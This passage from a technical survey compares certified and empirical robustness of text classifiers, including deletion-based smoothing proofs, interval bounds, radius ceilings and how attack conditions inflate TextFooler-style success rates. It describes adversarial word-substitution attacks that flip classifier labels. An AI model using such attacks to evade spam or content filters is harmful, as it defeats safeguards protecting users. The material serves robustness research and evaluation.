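The correction requires access to the raw scores. The tester chooses the temperature that best fits the probabilities to the correct labels of some other texts, then attacks a copy of the model that uses this temperature. The tester then runs the unmodified model on the altered texts and counts only the flips that occur there. This fit did not work well for an extremely underconfident version of the model, whose confidence averaged 50.00007%. Choosing the temperature at which an attack succeeded most often worked better and brought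 accuracy under TextFooler down to 17.82% again.

Developers can cause the same distortion by accident. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa normally but rescaled every training update to a fixed size, the model became overconfident. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 47.22%, but fell to 18.79% after they corrected the temperature. DDi-AT, a training method meant to improve robustness, includes this rescaling, and the same correction lowered its accuracy from 56.54% to 18.36%. Testing DDi-AT on altered texts that had fooled the original model exposed little of this weakness, as it still classified 52.47% correctly. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the predicted labels, so an attack that uses only labels would avoid the problem.

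Noise in the scores could have a similar effect on AdaptDel and CERT-ED. During the attack tests, these methods estimated their scores from votes on 100 randomly shortened copies of each text. A vote share near 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which can easily hide a 1-point drop caused by removing a word. Their accuracy under attack may therefore look better than it is.

Raising the temperature during training had a more lasting effect, because it trains the model to separate its raw scores further, and that separation remains after a tester corrects the temperature. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler after correction was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% when the training temperature was normal. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point. The 26.83% is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it.

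## Guarantees for every text within k edits

An attack can fail even when a better search would have changed the label. A certificate is a proof, for one text, that no attack within the certified radius can change the label.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe such certificates as sound but not complete, since a label without one may be just as stable. Certified accuracy at k, or CA(k), is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, RA(k), while attacks give an upper bound:

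CA(k) ≤ RA(k) ≤ A(k) / N

where A(k) is the number of texts, out of N, that are still classified correctly after an attack. If certificates cover 50 of 100 texts at k = 3 and 70 survive the attack, robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%. The other 20 texts remain undecided.

### Interval bounds for substitutions

Two groups published certificates for word or character substitutions in 2019, one led by Robin Jia and the other by Po-Sen Huang. Both used interval bound propagation, which replaces each number inside a neural network with a range that must contain it. Suppose that "good" has two permitted synonyms, that the network represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and that it computes the score 2a − b, where a score above 0 means "positive":

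| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| fine | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The range for a is 0.5 to 0.8 and the range for b is 0.2 to 0.4. The score is lowest when a is smallest, because its weight is positive, and b is largest, because its weight is negative. This gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The same reasoning gives a highest score of 1.4. The whole range is above 0, so none of the three words can change the label.

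In real networks, the method repeats this calculation for each layer. Many networks also replace negative numbers with 0 between layers, and the method does the same to both ends of each range. The resulting range is valid but pessimistic. No word in the table scores 0.6, because that score combines the a value of "decent" with the b value of "fine".

The method can handle changes to every word at once. A 38-word text with eight synonyms per word has about 10^36 versions, and one pass of interval arithmetic covers them all. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the method fails if any word may replace any other. Every position then has the same very wide range, so the ranges cover every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all those texts the same label.

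Jia's group avoided this by allowing only synonyms. Po-Sen Huang's group, which studied replacements by neighbouring keys on a keyboard, computed the ranges later in the network, after it had combined the information from all positions. This method requires a separate run for each possible single replacement, which can be tens of thousands of runs for a long text.

### Smoothing over synonyms and masked words

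Interval bounds require access to the network's weights and a separate rule for each type of layer, but randomized smoothing requires neither. It runs an existing classifier, called the base classifier, on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, which is called the smoothed classifier.

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. Texts that differ by one synonym produce many of the same copies, so their votes cannot differ much. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask symbol. Its certificates cover replacement by any word, not just a synonym.

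The argument for masking is short. Suppose a text has n words, each copy leaves s of them visible, and somebody has changed d words. The share of masking patterns that hide all d changed words is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

When a pattern hides every changed word, the original and changed texts give identical copies, so the base classifier gives identical votes. Only the other patterns can produce different votes. For a 40-word text with 2 changed words, where each pattern leaves 4 words visible, 80.8% of patterns hide both changes, so no label's vote share can move by more than 19.2 percentage points. If the leading label has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the leader keeps at least 70.8% and the runner-up reaches at most 29.2%, so no choice of two replacement words can change the label.

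This argument fails when even a single word is inserted. Every masked copy of "the film was good" has four symbols, while those of "the film was really good" have five, so no copy of one text matches a copy of the other. A base classifier could, in principle, vote "positive" on every four-symbol copy and "negative" on every five-symbol copy. The proof cannot rule this out because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the bound on the change in votes rises to 100 points. Interval bounds also fail because they assume a fixed number of positions.

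### The random-deletion proof

Deleting words instead of masking them allows a guarantee to cover texts of different lengths, because they can shrink to the same remaining words. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) used deletion to certify malware detectors, which classify program files as sequences of bytes. Its certificates cover insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the smoothing only deletes. In 2024, *CERT-ED* extended the method to text and to more than two labels.

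The smoothed classifier makes each copy by deleting each word independently with probability p. For example, let x be a 38-word review containing the sentence "the film was good", and let x̄ be the same review with that sentence changed to "the movie was really good". Suppose p = 0.9 and 98% of the votes on x are for "positive". The proof compares the vote shares of x and x̄ in five steps.

1. Find the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Here it has 37 words. It leaves out a = 1 word of x ("film") and b = 2 words of x̄ ("movie" and "really").
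2. Compute how often random deletion removes all the left-out words. This happens in p^a = 90% of copies of x and p^b = 81% of copies of x̄.
3. In those copies, only words from the common list remain, and each survives with the same probability in both texts. The base classifier therefore votes "positive" equally often in both cases. Call this share q.
4. Use the votes on x to find the smallest possible q. At most, all of the other 10% of copies voted "positive", so 0.98 ≤ 0.9q + 0.1, and q is at least 97.8%.
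5. Apply q to x̄. Even if none of its other copies vote "positive", its share is at least 0.81 × 97.8%, or 79.2%.

In general, if P_y(x) is the vote share of label y on text x,

P_y(x̄) ≥ p^(b−a) × (P_y(x) − 1 + p^a)

The same steps give an upper bound for any other label y′:

P_y′(x̄) ≤ p^(b−a) × P_y′(x) + 1 − p^b

If "negative" gets 2% of the votes on x, it gets at most 20.8% on x̄. "Positive" therefore still wins, however the base classifier labels copies that contain "film", "movie" or "really".

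Huang and colleagues call the lower bound in RS-Del loose. It uses only one way of aligning the two texts, although deleting words can reduce texts with repeated words to the same remainder in other ways. It also assumes that every copy of x̄ containing a word left out of the alignment gets a different label. The resulting radius is valid but smaller than it could be.

### The radius and its ceiling

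A certificate has to cover every text within r edits, not just one. An insertion adds at most 1 to b and a deletion at most 1 to a, while a substitution can add 1 to both. The worst case for the radius is therefore r substitutions, with a = b = r. Let m1 be a lower bound on the leading label's vote share and m2 an upper bound on the runner-up's. After r substitutions, the leader has at least m1 − 1 + p^r and the runner-up at most m2 + 1 − p^r. The leader stays ahead if

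p^r > (2 + m2 − m1) / 2

and the certified radius is

r = floor(log_p((2 + m2 − m1) / 2))

where "floor" means rounding down. For p = 0.9, m1 = 0.98 and m2 = 0.02, the fraction is 0.52. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 6.2, so the radius is 6.

Rearranging the inequality shows how far ahead the leading label must be to certify each radius at p = 0.9:

| Radius | Copies without any substituted word | Lead needed, in percentage points |
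|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 38.0 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 54.2 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 68.8 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 81.9 |
| 6 | 53.1% | 93.7 |
| 7 | 47.8% | 104.3 |

A lead cannot exceed 100 points, so a radius of 7 is impossible at this deletion rate. When the votes are unanimous (m1 = 1 and m2 = 0), the formula becomes floor(log_p(1/2)), so the largest possible radius is 3 for p = 0.8, 6 for p = 0.9 and 13 for p = 0.95.

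No proof that uses only the same vote shares could raise this ceiling. Suppose a base classifier votes "negative" on any copy that contains at least one of seven particular words, none of which are in the original review, and votes "positive" on every copy of that review. If those seven words replace seven words in the review, 52.2% of the copies at p = 0.9 keep at least one new word, so the majority label changes. Real base classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but unanimous votes on the original review do not rule it out.

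The malware results show how strongly the ceiling can determine a published radius. On one collection of program files, with edits counted in bytes, RS-Del had these median radii:

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | Median radius | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
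| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median guarantee rises from 6 to 68 bytes because a higher deletion rate raises the maximum that can be guaranteed. This does not show that the detector trained at 99% withstands eleven times as many edits as the one trained at 90%. The smallest number of edits that would actually change a typical file's classification could be far above 6 for both detectors.

### Accuracy and radii on text

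For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa as the base classifier and trained it on texts with words deleted. They used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 more to compute the radius, at 95% confidence. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the median certified radius in words. LUN is a second collection of unreliable news.

| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
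|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (38) | 94.84% | 93.33%, radius 2 | 91.72%, radius 3 | 87.75%, radius 3 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.47% | 89.60%, radius 1 | 88.26%, radius 2 | 85.58%, radius 3 |
| Spam-assassin (228) | 98.02% | 97.81%, radius 3 | 97.81%, radius 6 | 97.81%, radius 10 |
| LUN (270) | 99.16% | 98.85%, radius 3 | 98.28%, radius 6 | 96.11%, radius 10 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.22% | 95.60%, radius 2 | 93.18%, radius 5 | 92.07%, radius 8 |
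| Ceiling | | radius 3 | radius 6 | radius 13 |

At p = 0.9, the spam messages and the LUN articles both have a median of 6, the highest value the formula can produce. These medians are therefore little guide to how much editing the classifiers withstand, and they cannot be used to tell which is more robust. At p = 0.95, both medians rise to 10, below the new maximum of 13, so the votes now limit the result.

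The ceiling also explains the results at lower deletion rates. At p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, all five datasets have a median radius of 1, the ceiling at both rates. At p = 0.5, all five medians are 0. A perfect vote would give a logarithm of exactly 1, but no one can confirm from a sample that a vote is perfect, so the estimate falls just below 1 and rounds down to 0.

AG-News and IMDB stay below the ceiling at most of the higher rates because the votes on their texts are closer. The median of 2 for IMDB at p = 0.9 corresponds to a lead of 38 to 54 points for the median review. IMDB also loses the most accuracy of the five datasets at p = 0.8 and p = 0.9, even though its reviews are about six times as long as the AG-News items. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way small changes, such as the presence of "not", can affect sentiment. When random deletion removes the "not" from "not good",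 the remaining words suggest the wrong label.

Raising the deletion rate does not always improve the guarantee enough to justify the lost accuracy. On AG-News, going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.95 lowers accuracy by 4 points and leaves the median radius at 3. At p = 0.99, accuracy falls to 25.05%. Deletion then removes every word from about 68% of the copies of a 38-word item, since 0.99^38 ≈ 0.68. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label wins the vote regardless of the item's text. With four equally common topics, accuracy is therefore about 25%.

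On SatNews, by contrast, the smoothed classifier at p = 0.8 was more accurate than the unsmoothed one. Making a classifier more robust therefore doesn't always reduce its accuracy, at least on long articles whose label depends on many words.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits only some lengths. At p = 0.9, an average AG-News item keeps about 4 words and an average SatNews article about 38. The article could lose more words and still be recognisable, and a higher rate would raise its ceiling. In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues therefore made the rate depend on the length of the text:

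deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − c / length)

Here p_min is the lowest rate allowed and c is roughly the number of words that a long text keeps. They chose c so that a text of average length has the same rate as under a fixed-rate method. For IMDB with p_min = 0.9, c is 23:

| Words in the review | Deletion rate | Words kept on average | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 6 |
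| 231 | about 90% | 23 | 6 |
| 460 | 95% | 23 | 13 |
| 1,150 | 98% | 23 | 34 |

Without the lower limit on the deletion rate, a 100-word review would have a rate of only 77% and a radius of at most 2. The shortest reviews would have no words deleted and a radius of 0.

The variable rate complicates the proof because inserting a word lengthens the text and slightly raises its deletion rate. The words common to both texts then no longer survive with the same probability, so step 3 of the fixed-rate proof fails. Huang and colleagues repair the proof by sorting the possible remainders by the number of words left. They then assume that the votes for the leading label came from the remainders whose probability falls the most when the text changes. This gives a valid lower bound for each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

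The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence, so a program doesn't have to examine individual texts. To test a radius of 6, it checks the 28 ways of dividing 6 edits among the three operations.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to tune how many words to keep for each group. Across Yelp reviews, spam messages, IMDB and LUN, the two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK. Accuracy on unaltered texts was at most 2 points lower.

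Part of this gain comes from deleting more words overall. With the same p_min, the basic version deletes at a higher rate than CERT-ED from every text longer than average, and never at a lower rate from the others. The few very long texts whose radius rises sharply also raise the mean more than the median, so the typical text may gain much less than 50%.

### Bounding the change per edit

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses neither random copies nor votes. It limits how far a single edit can move the classifier's output. Let g(x) be the difference between the raw scores of the leading label and another label. If one edit can never change g by more than G, then

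|g(x) − g(x̄)| ≤ G × (Levenshtein distance between x and x̄)

and the label holds up to a distance of floor(g(x) / G), using the smallest value over all the other labels. With G = 1 and a score difference of 2.7, two edits can lower the difference to 0.7 at worst, so the certified radius is 2.

The method applies to convolutional networks, an older design that passes a small window of weights along the text. Substituting a symbol replaces its list of numbers, while inserting or deleting a symbol adds or removes a list. The network's weights limit the size of each change. Each convolutional layer can then enlarge the change by at most a factor computed from the weights in its window, and G is the product of these factors across all layers. Insertions are no harder to handle, because the window uses the same weights at every position and so computes the same values for the text that the insertion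 shifts.

Using the product assumes that every layer enlarges the change as much as it can, which rarely happens, so G could easily be too large to certify anything. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore train the network under a constraint that keeps G at 1. A single run of the classifier then gives the radius with no sampling error. They report that certification is four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with existing methods.

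The resulting guarantees are modest. Verified accuracy on AG-News is 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. A distance of 2 covers two typing errors or the change from "now" to "not". It does not cover replacing "film" with "movie", which takes five character edits, or inserting "not" and a space, which takes four.

A word-level certificate can still be roughly compared with a character-level one. Changing one character usually alters one word, and adding or removing a space counts as at most two word edits, so every single-character edit is within a word distance of 2. On AG-News at p = 0.8, CERT-ED has a median radius of 2 words and mislabels 6.67% of the texts. Even if all the mislabelled texts had a radius of at least 2, CERT-ED would guarantee correct labels under any single-character edit for at least 43% of texts, at its stated confidence. LipsLev guarantees 38.80%, with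 no sampling error and a tiny fraction of the computation.

### What a smoothing certificate leaves open

The guarantee from random deletion applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a developer certifies a spam filter using thousands of votes per message, then deploys the base classifier alone to save time, the deployed filter has no guarantee.

Even the smoothed classifier is an idealisation, because computing its exact vote shares would require running the base classifier on every possible set of deletions. A deployed system samples a limited number of copies, and its majority can differ from the true one when the vote is close. The certificate ensures only that the original label stays ahead in the true vote. In the example with p = 0.9 and a 98% vote, the label's share could fall as low as 51.1% after six edits. At that share, a system drawing 1,000 copies would return the wrong label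 about 23% of the time. RS-Del reduces this risk by returning no label when the vote is too close to call.

The stated confidence also applies to each text separately. At 95%, the sample has at most a 5% chance of giving a misleading bound for a given text, so on average up to 5 in 100 texts could receive an invalid certificate. A strict tester would therefore treat a certified accuracy of 60% as a robust accuracy of only about 55%.

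Raising the confidence level reduces the radius little or not at all when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all 4,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the leading share is 99.9% at 95% confidence and 99.8% at 99.9% confidence. Both bounds give a radius of 6 at p = 0.9.

### Larger radii from additional assumptions

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapt masking to large language models and report larger certified radii than earlier methods. A language model first shortens the text to a fixed number of important words. The program then masks some of them, fills the gaps with similar words and sorts the resulting copies into clusters by meaning. It counts votes only in the largest cluster. The bound on how far a vote share can move after d substitutions is

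γ × (1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s))

With γ = 1, this is the earlier masking bound. Wang and colleagues allow any γ between 0 and 1 and describe it as the stability of the filled-in meaning.

The certified radius depends heavily on γ. For a shortened text of 40 words with 4 visible and a lead of 96 points, it is 5 with γ = 1 and 21 with γ = 0.5. The radius of 21 is proven only if 0.5 is a valid upper bound for every text within 21 substitutions. A base classifier that changes its vote whenever it receives a substituted word would need γ = 1, so a smaller value is an assumption about the language model.

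The argument can also fail because of how the program fills the gaps. Masking works because hiding the changed words makes the two copies identical, and this remains true if the program chooses the new words from the visible ones alone. But Wang and colleagues' faster method looks up synonyms of the hidden word in WordNet, a dictionary database, so the replacement depends on that word. "Good" might become "fine" while "bad" becomes "poor", and the two copies would still differ. A classifier that reacts to this one word could then change all its votes after a single substitution, and no γ up to 1 would cover such a change for a text of ordinary length.

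An edit could also change which copies belong to the largest cluster. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering improves the radius if it raises the leading label's share and lowers the other labels' shares, but an edited text may not meet that condition. The radius applies to the shortened text rather than the full text. One substitution in the full text could lead the language model to select different words, changing several positions in the shortened text at once.

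The method still guarantees that substitutions within its radius in the shortened text won't change the label, provided that γ = 1, gaps are filled using only the visible words, and votes are counted over all copies. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the radius as an estimate of stability than as a proof.

### Guarantees on average over many texts

Zargarbashi and colleagues openly give up the guarantee for individual texts in order to reduce the cost. They replace the expensive certificate with a cheap test, called a proxy, which can be as simple as checking whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a calibration set of unlabelled inputs so that

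Pr(the proxy approves an input whose label a perturbation has changed) ≤ α

The probability is an average over future inputs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single input. It is also the share of false approvals among all inputs, so the share among approved inputs can be higher. If α is 5% and the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 8.9% of the approved ones could have a changed label.

The main test used photographs. Ordinary randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of them, using 1,950 classifier runs per image. The proxy approved 56.11% with one run per image, or 51 including the runs needed to choose the label. Using the full certificate only for images the proxy rejected raised the share to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image. This share is slightly higher than with smoothing alone because the proxy can approve images that the full certificate would not.

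The guarantee requires the original inputs to come from the same source as the calibration set. The attacker may then choose the worst perturbation of each one. The guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who writes messages unlike those in the calibration set, or one who finds a single falsely approved message and sends it repeatedly.

The trade is less attractive under edit distance if the proxy relies on the random-deletion bound. At p = 0.9, that bound allows one substitution to raise the probability of a false approval by 10 percentage points, so it cannot guarantee α = 5% even at k = 1. That guarantee would require a deletion rate above 95% for one edit and about 99% for five. At 99%, CERT-ED's accuracy was 85.81% on SatNews and 25.05% on AG-News.

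## Comparing models when the allowed edits differ

The meaning of "robust at k = 2" depends on which edits the tester allows. If each word has eight permitted synonyms and nothing else may change, 417 texts lie within two edits of "the film was good". If any of 50,265 words may replace any other, about 15 billion texts do, and allowing insertions and deletions adds more. A classifier could keep its label on all 417 texts and change it on millions of the others, so two testers who allow different edits could correctly disagree about whether it is robust at k = 2.

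Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the texts that an attack may produce from a text x as

S(x) = all texts T(x) for which C₁(x, T(x)), …, C_m(x, T(x)) all hold

where T is an allowed change and each C is a check, such as a test of grammar or of similarity in meaning. When one such set contains another, a classifier that is stable on the larger set is also stable on the smaller one, so its robust accuracy on the larger set cannot be higher. When neither contains the other, a result for one implies little about the other.

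### Radii for different operations

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues give a separate certified radius for each of the seven combinations of insertion, deletion and substitution. They need only three formulas, where p is again the deletion rate and m1 and m2 are the bounds on the vote shares of the leading label and the runner-up. For m1 = 0.98, m2 = 0.02 and p = 0.9, the radii are:

| Edits the attacker may make | Formula, before rounding down | Radius |
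|---|---|---|
| Substitutions, with or without other edits | log_p((2 + m2 − m1) / 2) | 6 |
| Deletions, with or without insertions | log_p(1 / (1 + m1 − m2)) | 6 |
| Insertions only | log_p(1 + m2 − m1) | 30 |

Every row has the same classifier, text and votes, but a paper that reported only the last row would make the classifier seem five times as robust.

The radius of 30 applies to the text that the classifier receives. If an attacker produced that text by inserting up to 30 words, the classifier gives the original the same label. With 30 inserted words, random deletion removes all of them in 0.9^30, or 4.2%, of the copies of the received text, and these copies look exactly like copies of the original. At worst, all the votes for "negative", 2% of the total, fall within that 4.2%. "Negative" would then have 47% of the votes on the original, so "positive" would still win. With 31 inserted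 words, only 3.8% of the copies lose all of them, and "negative" could win.

Testers usually start from a clean text instead and ask how many words an attacker could insert without changing the label. That radius is only 6. After six insertions, 47% of the copies contain at least one new word, and the radius is calculated as if all of them vote for the other label. For deletions the figures are reversed, with a radius of 6 from the received text and 30 from the clean one. A radius for insertions alone or deletions alone is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states which text the edits are counted from.

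Unlike the other radii, the insertion-only radius also has no upper limit set by the deletion rate. If all 4,000 copies vote the same way, the insertion-only radius is about 60, while the radius for arbitrary edits stays at 6.

Even the two radii of 6 in the table give different guarantees. A radius of 6 covers six replaced words if a substitution counts as one edit, but three if the attacker can only insert and delete, because replacing a word then takes two edits.

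### Text-CRS and its radius of 0

Two methods can also use the same name for an operation and measure it differently. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) present Text-CRS, a smoothing method with guarantees for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They tested it on news topics and on Amazon and IMDB reviews, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, which they describe as a 64% improvement on the best earlier methods. They call their radii "practical" because each corresponds to a number of changed words. But Huang and colleagues, who left Text-CRS out of their experiments, calculate that its certified radius in edit distance is 0 for texts of more than two words.

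The two accounts are compatible because Text-CRS doesn't limit changes by edit distance. It represents a text as a sequence of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words in a model. Deleting a word turns its vector into a blank, moves the blank to the end and shifts the later words forward. The guarantee for deletions limits both the number of vectors that change and the total number of places the words move.

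Deleting the first word of a 38-word text moves that word 37 places and each of the other 37 words one place, for a total of 74. In general, deleting r words from the front of an n-word text moves words a total of 2r(n − r) places. According to Huang and colleagues, the limit on movement can never exceed n, even if the votes are unanimous, so for this text it is at most 38. The guarantee therefore does not cover deleting the first word, whereas a radius of 1 in edit distance would cover every single-word deletion.

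The guarantee may still cover many deletions. Removing the 30th of the 38 words moves words by a total of only 16 places, and with the highest possible limit the guarantee would cover deletions in roughly the second half of the text. The calculation also assumes that the text fills every position the classifier reads, but Text-CRS pads shorter texts with blanks. In a row of 128 positions, deleting the first of 38 words still moves words by a total of 74 places, but the limit could be as high as 128, so the argument doesn't rule out a radius of 1 for deletions in such a row.

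For insertions, Text-CRS also limits how far the word vectors may change. Huang and colleagues note that the published limits are smaller than the largest distance between two word vectors, so the guarantee cannot cover every word an attacker might insert.

Ten swaps of neighbouring words in separate places move words by only 20 places in total, but they take at least ten edits, more than CERT-ED's maximum of 6 at a deletion rate of 0.9. Each method covers some texts that the other does not, so a reader cannot rank the methods by comparing the 81.7% with a certified accuracy from CERT-ED.

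### Characters, words and tokens

The unit of counting changes the distance too. Language models read tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program called a tokenizer splits a text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the example of a tokenizer that has "revolution" as a single token and also has "re", "v", "ol", "ution" and every single letter. With that tokenizer, three changes have these distances:

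| Change | Characters | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling "revolution" as "revalution" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Deleting "revolution" and a space | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting "revolution" into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The misspelling costs five token edits because "revalution" isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "re", "v", "a", "l" and "ution".

The change in the last row leaves the text as it is and alters only how it is split into tokens. Steger and colleagues report that random splits reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%. Making this change requires feeding tokens directly to the model, because ordinary software always splits a given text the same way.

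Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much misspellings and word deletions change the output of five tokenizers. They replaced 10% of the characters in one test and deleted 10% of the words in another, then divided the token-level Levenshtein distance by the original number of tokens. The result was 0.66 to 0.86 for characters and 0.09 to 0.11 for words, so the effect of the character edits was about 6 to 10 times as large. But replacing 10% of a text's characters takes several times as many edits as deleting 10% of its words. Per edit, a character replacement changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a word deletion 1.0 to 1.7, so the effect was closer to 2 or 3 times as large.

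Converting all the edit distances to tokens wouldn't give a common scale either. At the same token distance, a word edit shifted a model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit.

The choice of edit unit can also hide differences between models. Tao and colleagues gave four models the same further training and tested how well they rated the similarity of sentences. One, CANINE, reads single characters, while the other three read word fragments. With 10% of the words deleted, all four kept 85% to 90% of their original score, but with 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% and the others 49% to 55%. The models rated similarity rather than assigning labels, so these results don't show how much their flip rates would differ.

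Results for one character edit and results for one word edit don't belong in the same column of a table. With 26 letters and the space, 928 texts lie within one character edit of "the film was good", compared with 452,382 within one word edit. A model that is stable on all 928 may still fail when "movie" replaces "film". A guarantee for two word edits can be converted into one for a single character edit, as in the comparison of CERT-ED with LipsLev, but the converted figure may greatly understate the model's stability under character edits.

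### Synonym lists and checks on meaning

Two tests that allow only word substitutions can still differ in where the new words come from and how similar the altered text must be to the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed how much these differences mattered for two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler uses a greedy search, while GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most successful ones. Their inventors claimed that the altered texts kept their meaning and grammar.

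On average, human raters did not agree that the altered texts kept their original meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When people saw a mix of original film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, they correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, as many human readers would have.

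Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its conditions. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. They chose the two similarity thresholds with the help of human ratings. Against the same BERT classifiers, the attack now rarely succeeded:

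| Dataset | Success, original conditions | Success, strict conditions | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

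On Yelp, the share of attacked reviews that kept their correct label rose from 6.8% to 94.7% for the same classifier, mostly because of the stricter limit on word similarity. Without that limit, the attack's success rate was 74.6%, compared with 22.9% without the sentence check and 5.8% without the grammar check.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language classifiers are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the strict conditions may also have excluded some harmless replacements. Some very small changes still altered the prediction, such as replacing "film" with "films" in a review that began "Skip the film", which changed it from negative to positive.

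On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, under TextFooler's original conditions, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts in this run and GeneticAttack's genetic search on 95.0%. Under the strict conditions, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Changing the conditions therefore changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search changed it by at most 4. TextFooler's originally reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its conditions were looser, not because its search was better.

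Yoo and colleagues found that this was a common problem. Researchers who proposed a new search method often changed the replacement words or the checks at the same time, then compared their success rate with one from an older attack. To separate the effects, Yoo and colleagues ran ten search methods with each of three sources of replacement words. The results against BERT on Yelp reviews were:

| Source of replacement words | Plain greedy search | Lowest and highest of the ten methods |
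|---|---|---|
| Similar word vectors | 39.5% | 29.9% to 47.2% |
| WordNet | 63.2% | 53.7% to 74.9% |
| HowNet, a dictionary database like WordNet | 93.2% | 72.3% to 96.6% |

The checks differed too. All three sets required the new word to be the same part of speech as the original and the whole text to stay similar. The word-vector set also required the two words to be similar, and the WordNet set used a different measure of text similarity. With HowNet, a method that edited words in random order succeeded on 72.3% of reviews. The best method with word vectors reached only 47.2%, using more than 20,000 queries per review on average. Someone who saw only those two figures would probably conclude that random order was the better search.

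These experiments describe attacks published up to 2020. Later researchers have adopted part of the advice. In the CERT-ED experiments, Huang and colleagues ran the same attacks on every classifier, using a modified version of TextAttack, a software package from the group behind both 2020 papers, and listed the results for each attack separately. On AG-News, with 90% of the words masked or deleted, the accuracies under attack were:

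| Attack | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| BAE, inserting words | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| TextFooler | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 47.7% | 56.9% |

RanMASK did better than CERT-ED under BAE and CLARE, the two attacks that can insert words, even though RanMASK's guarantee covers only substitutions. The difference is small for BAE, and CLARE searched harder against CERT-ED, so these results don't establish that RanMASK resists insertions better. They do show that the edits a guarantee covers are a poor guide to which attacks will succeed.

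Researchers have not settled on common conditions. Xu and colleagues used a similarity measure to check meaning, while Li, Xue and colleagues used an entailment model, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable, even at the same k.

### Counting the texts that a guarantee covers

CERT-ED and RanMASK use different distances, so Huang and colleagues also compared them by certified cardinality, the number of distinct texts that a certificate covers. The counts are exact for RanMASK and lower bounds for CERT-ED. Perturbation strength is the share of words that each method masks or deletes, and the entries are medians over the test texts:

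| Dataset and strength | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 80% | radius 2, 10^12.25 texts | radius 2, at least 10^12.65 texts |
| AG-News, 90% | radius 4, 10^22.91 texts | radius 3, at least 10^18.65 texts |
| SatNews, 95% | radius 7, 10^47.09 texts | radius 8, at least 10^54.76 texts |

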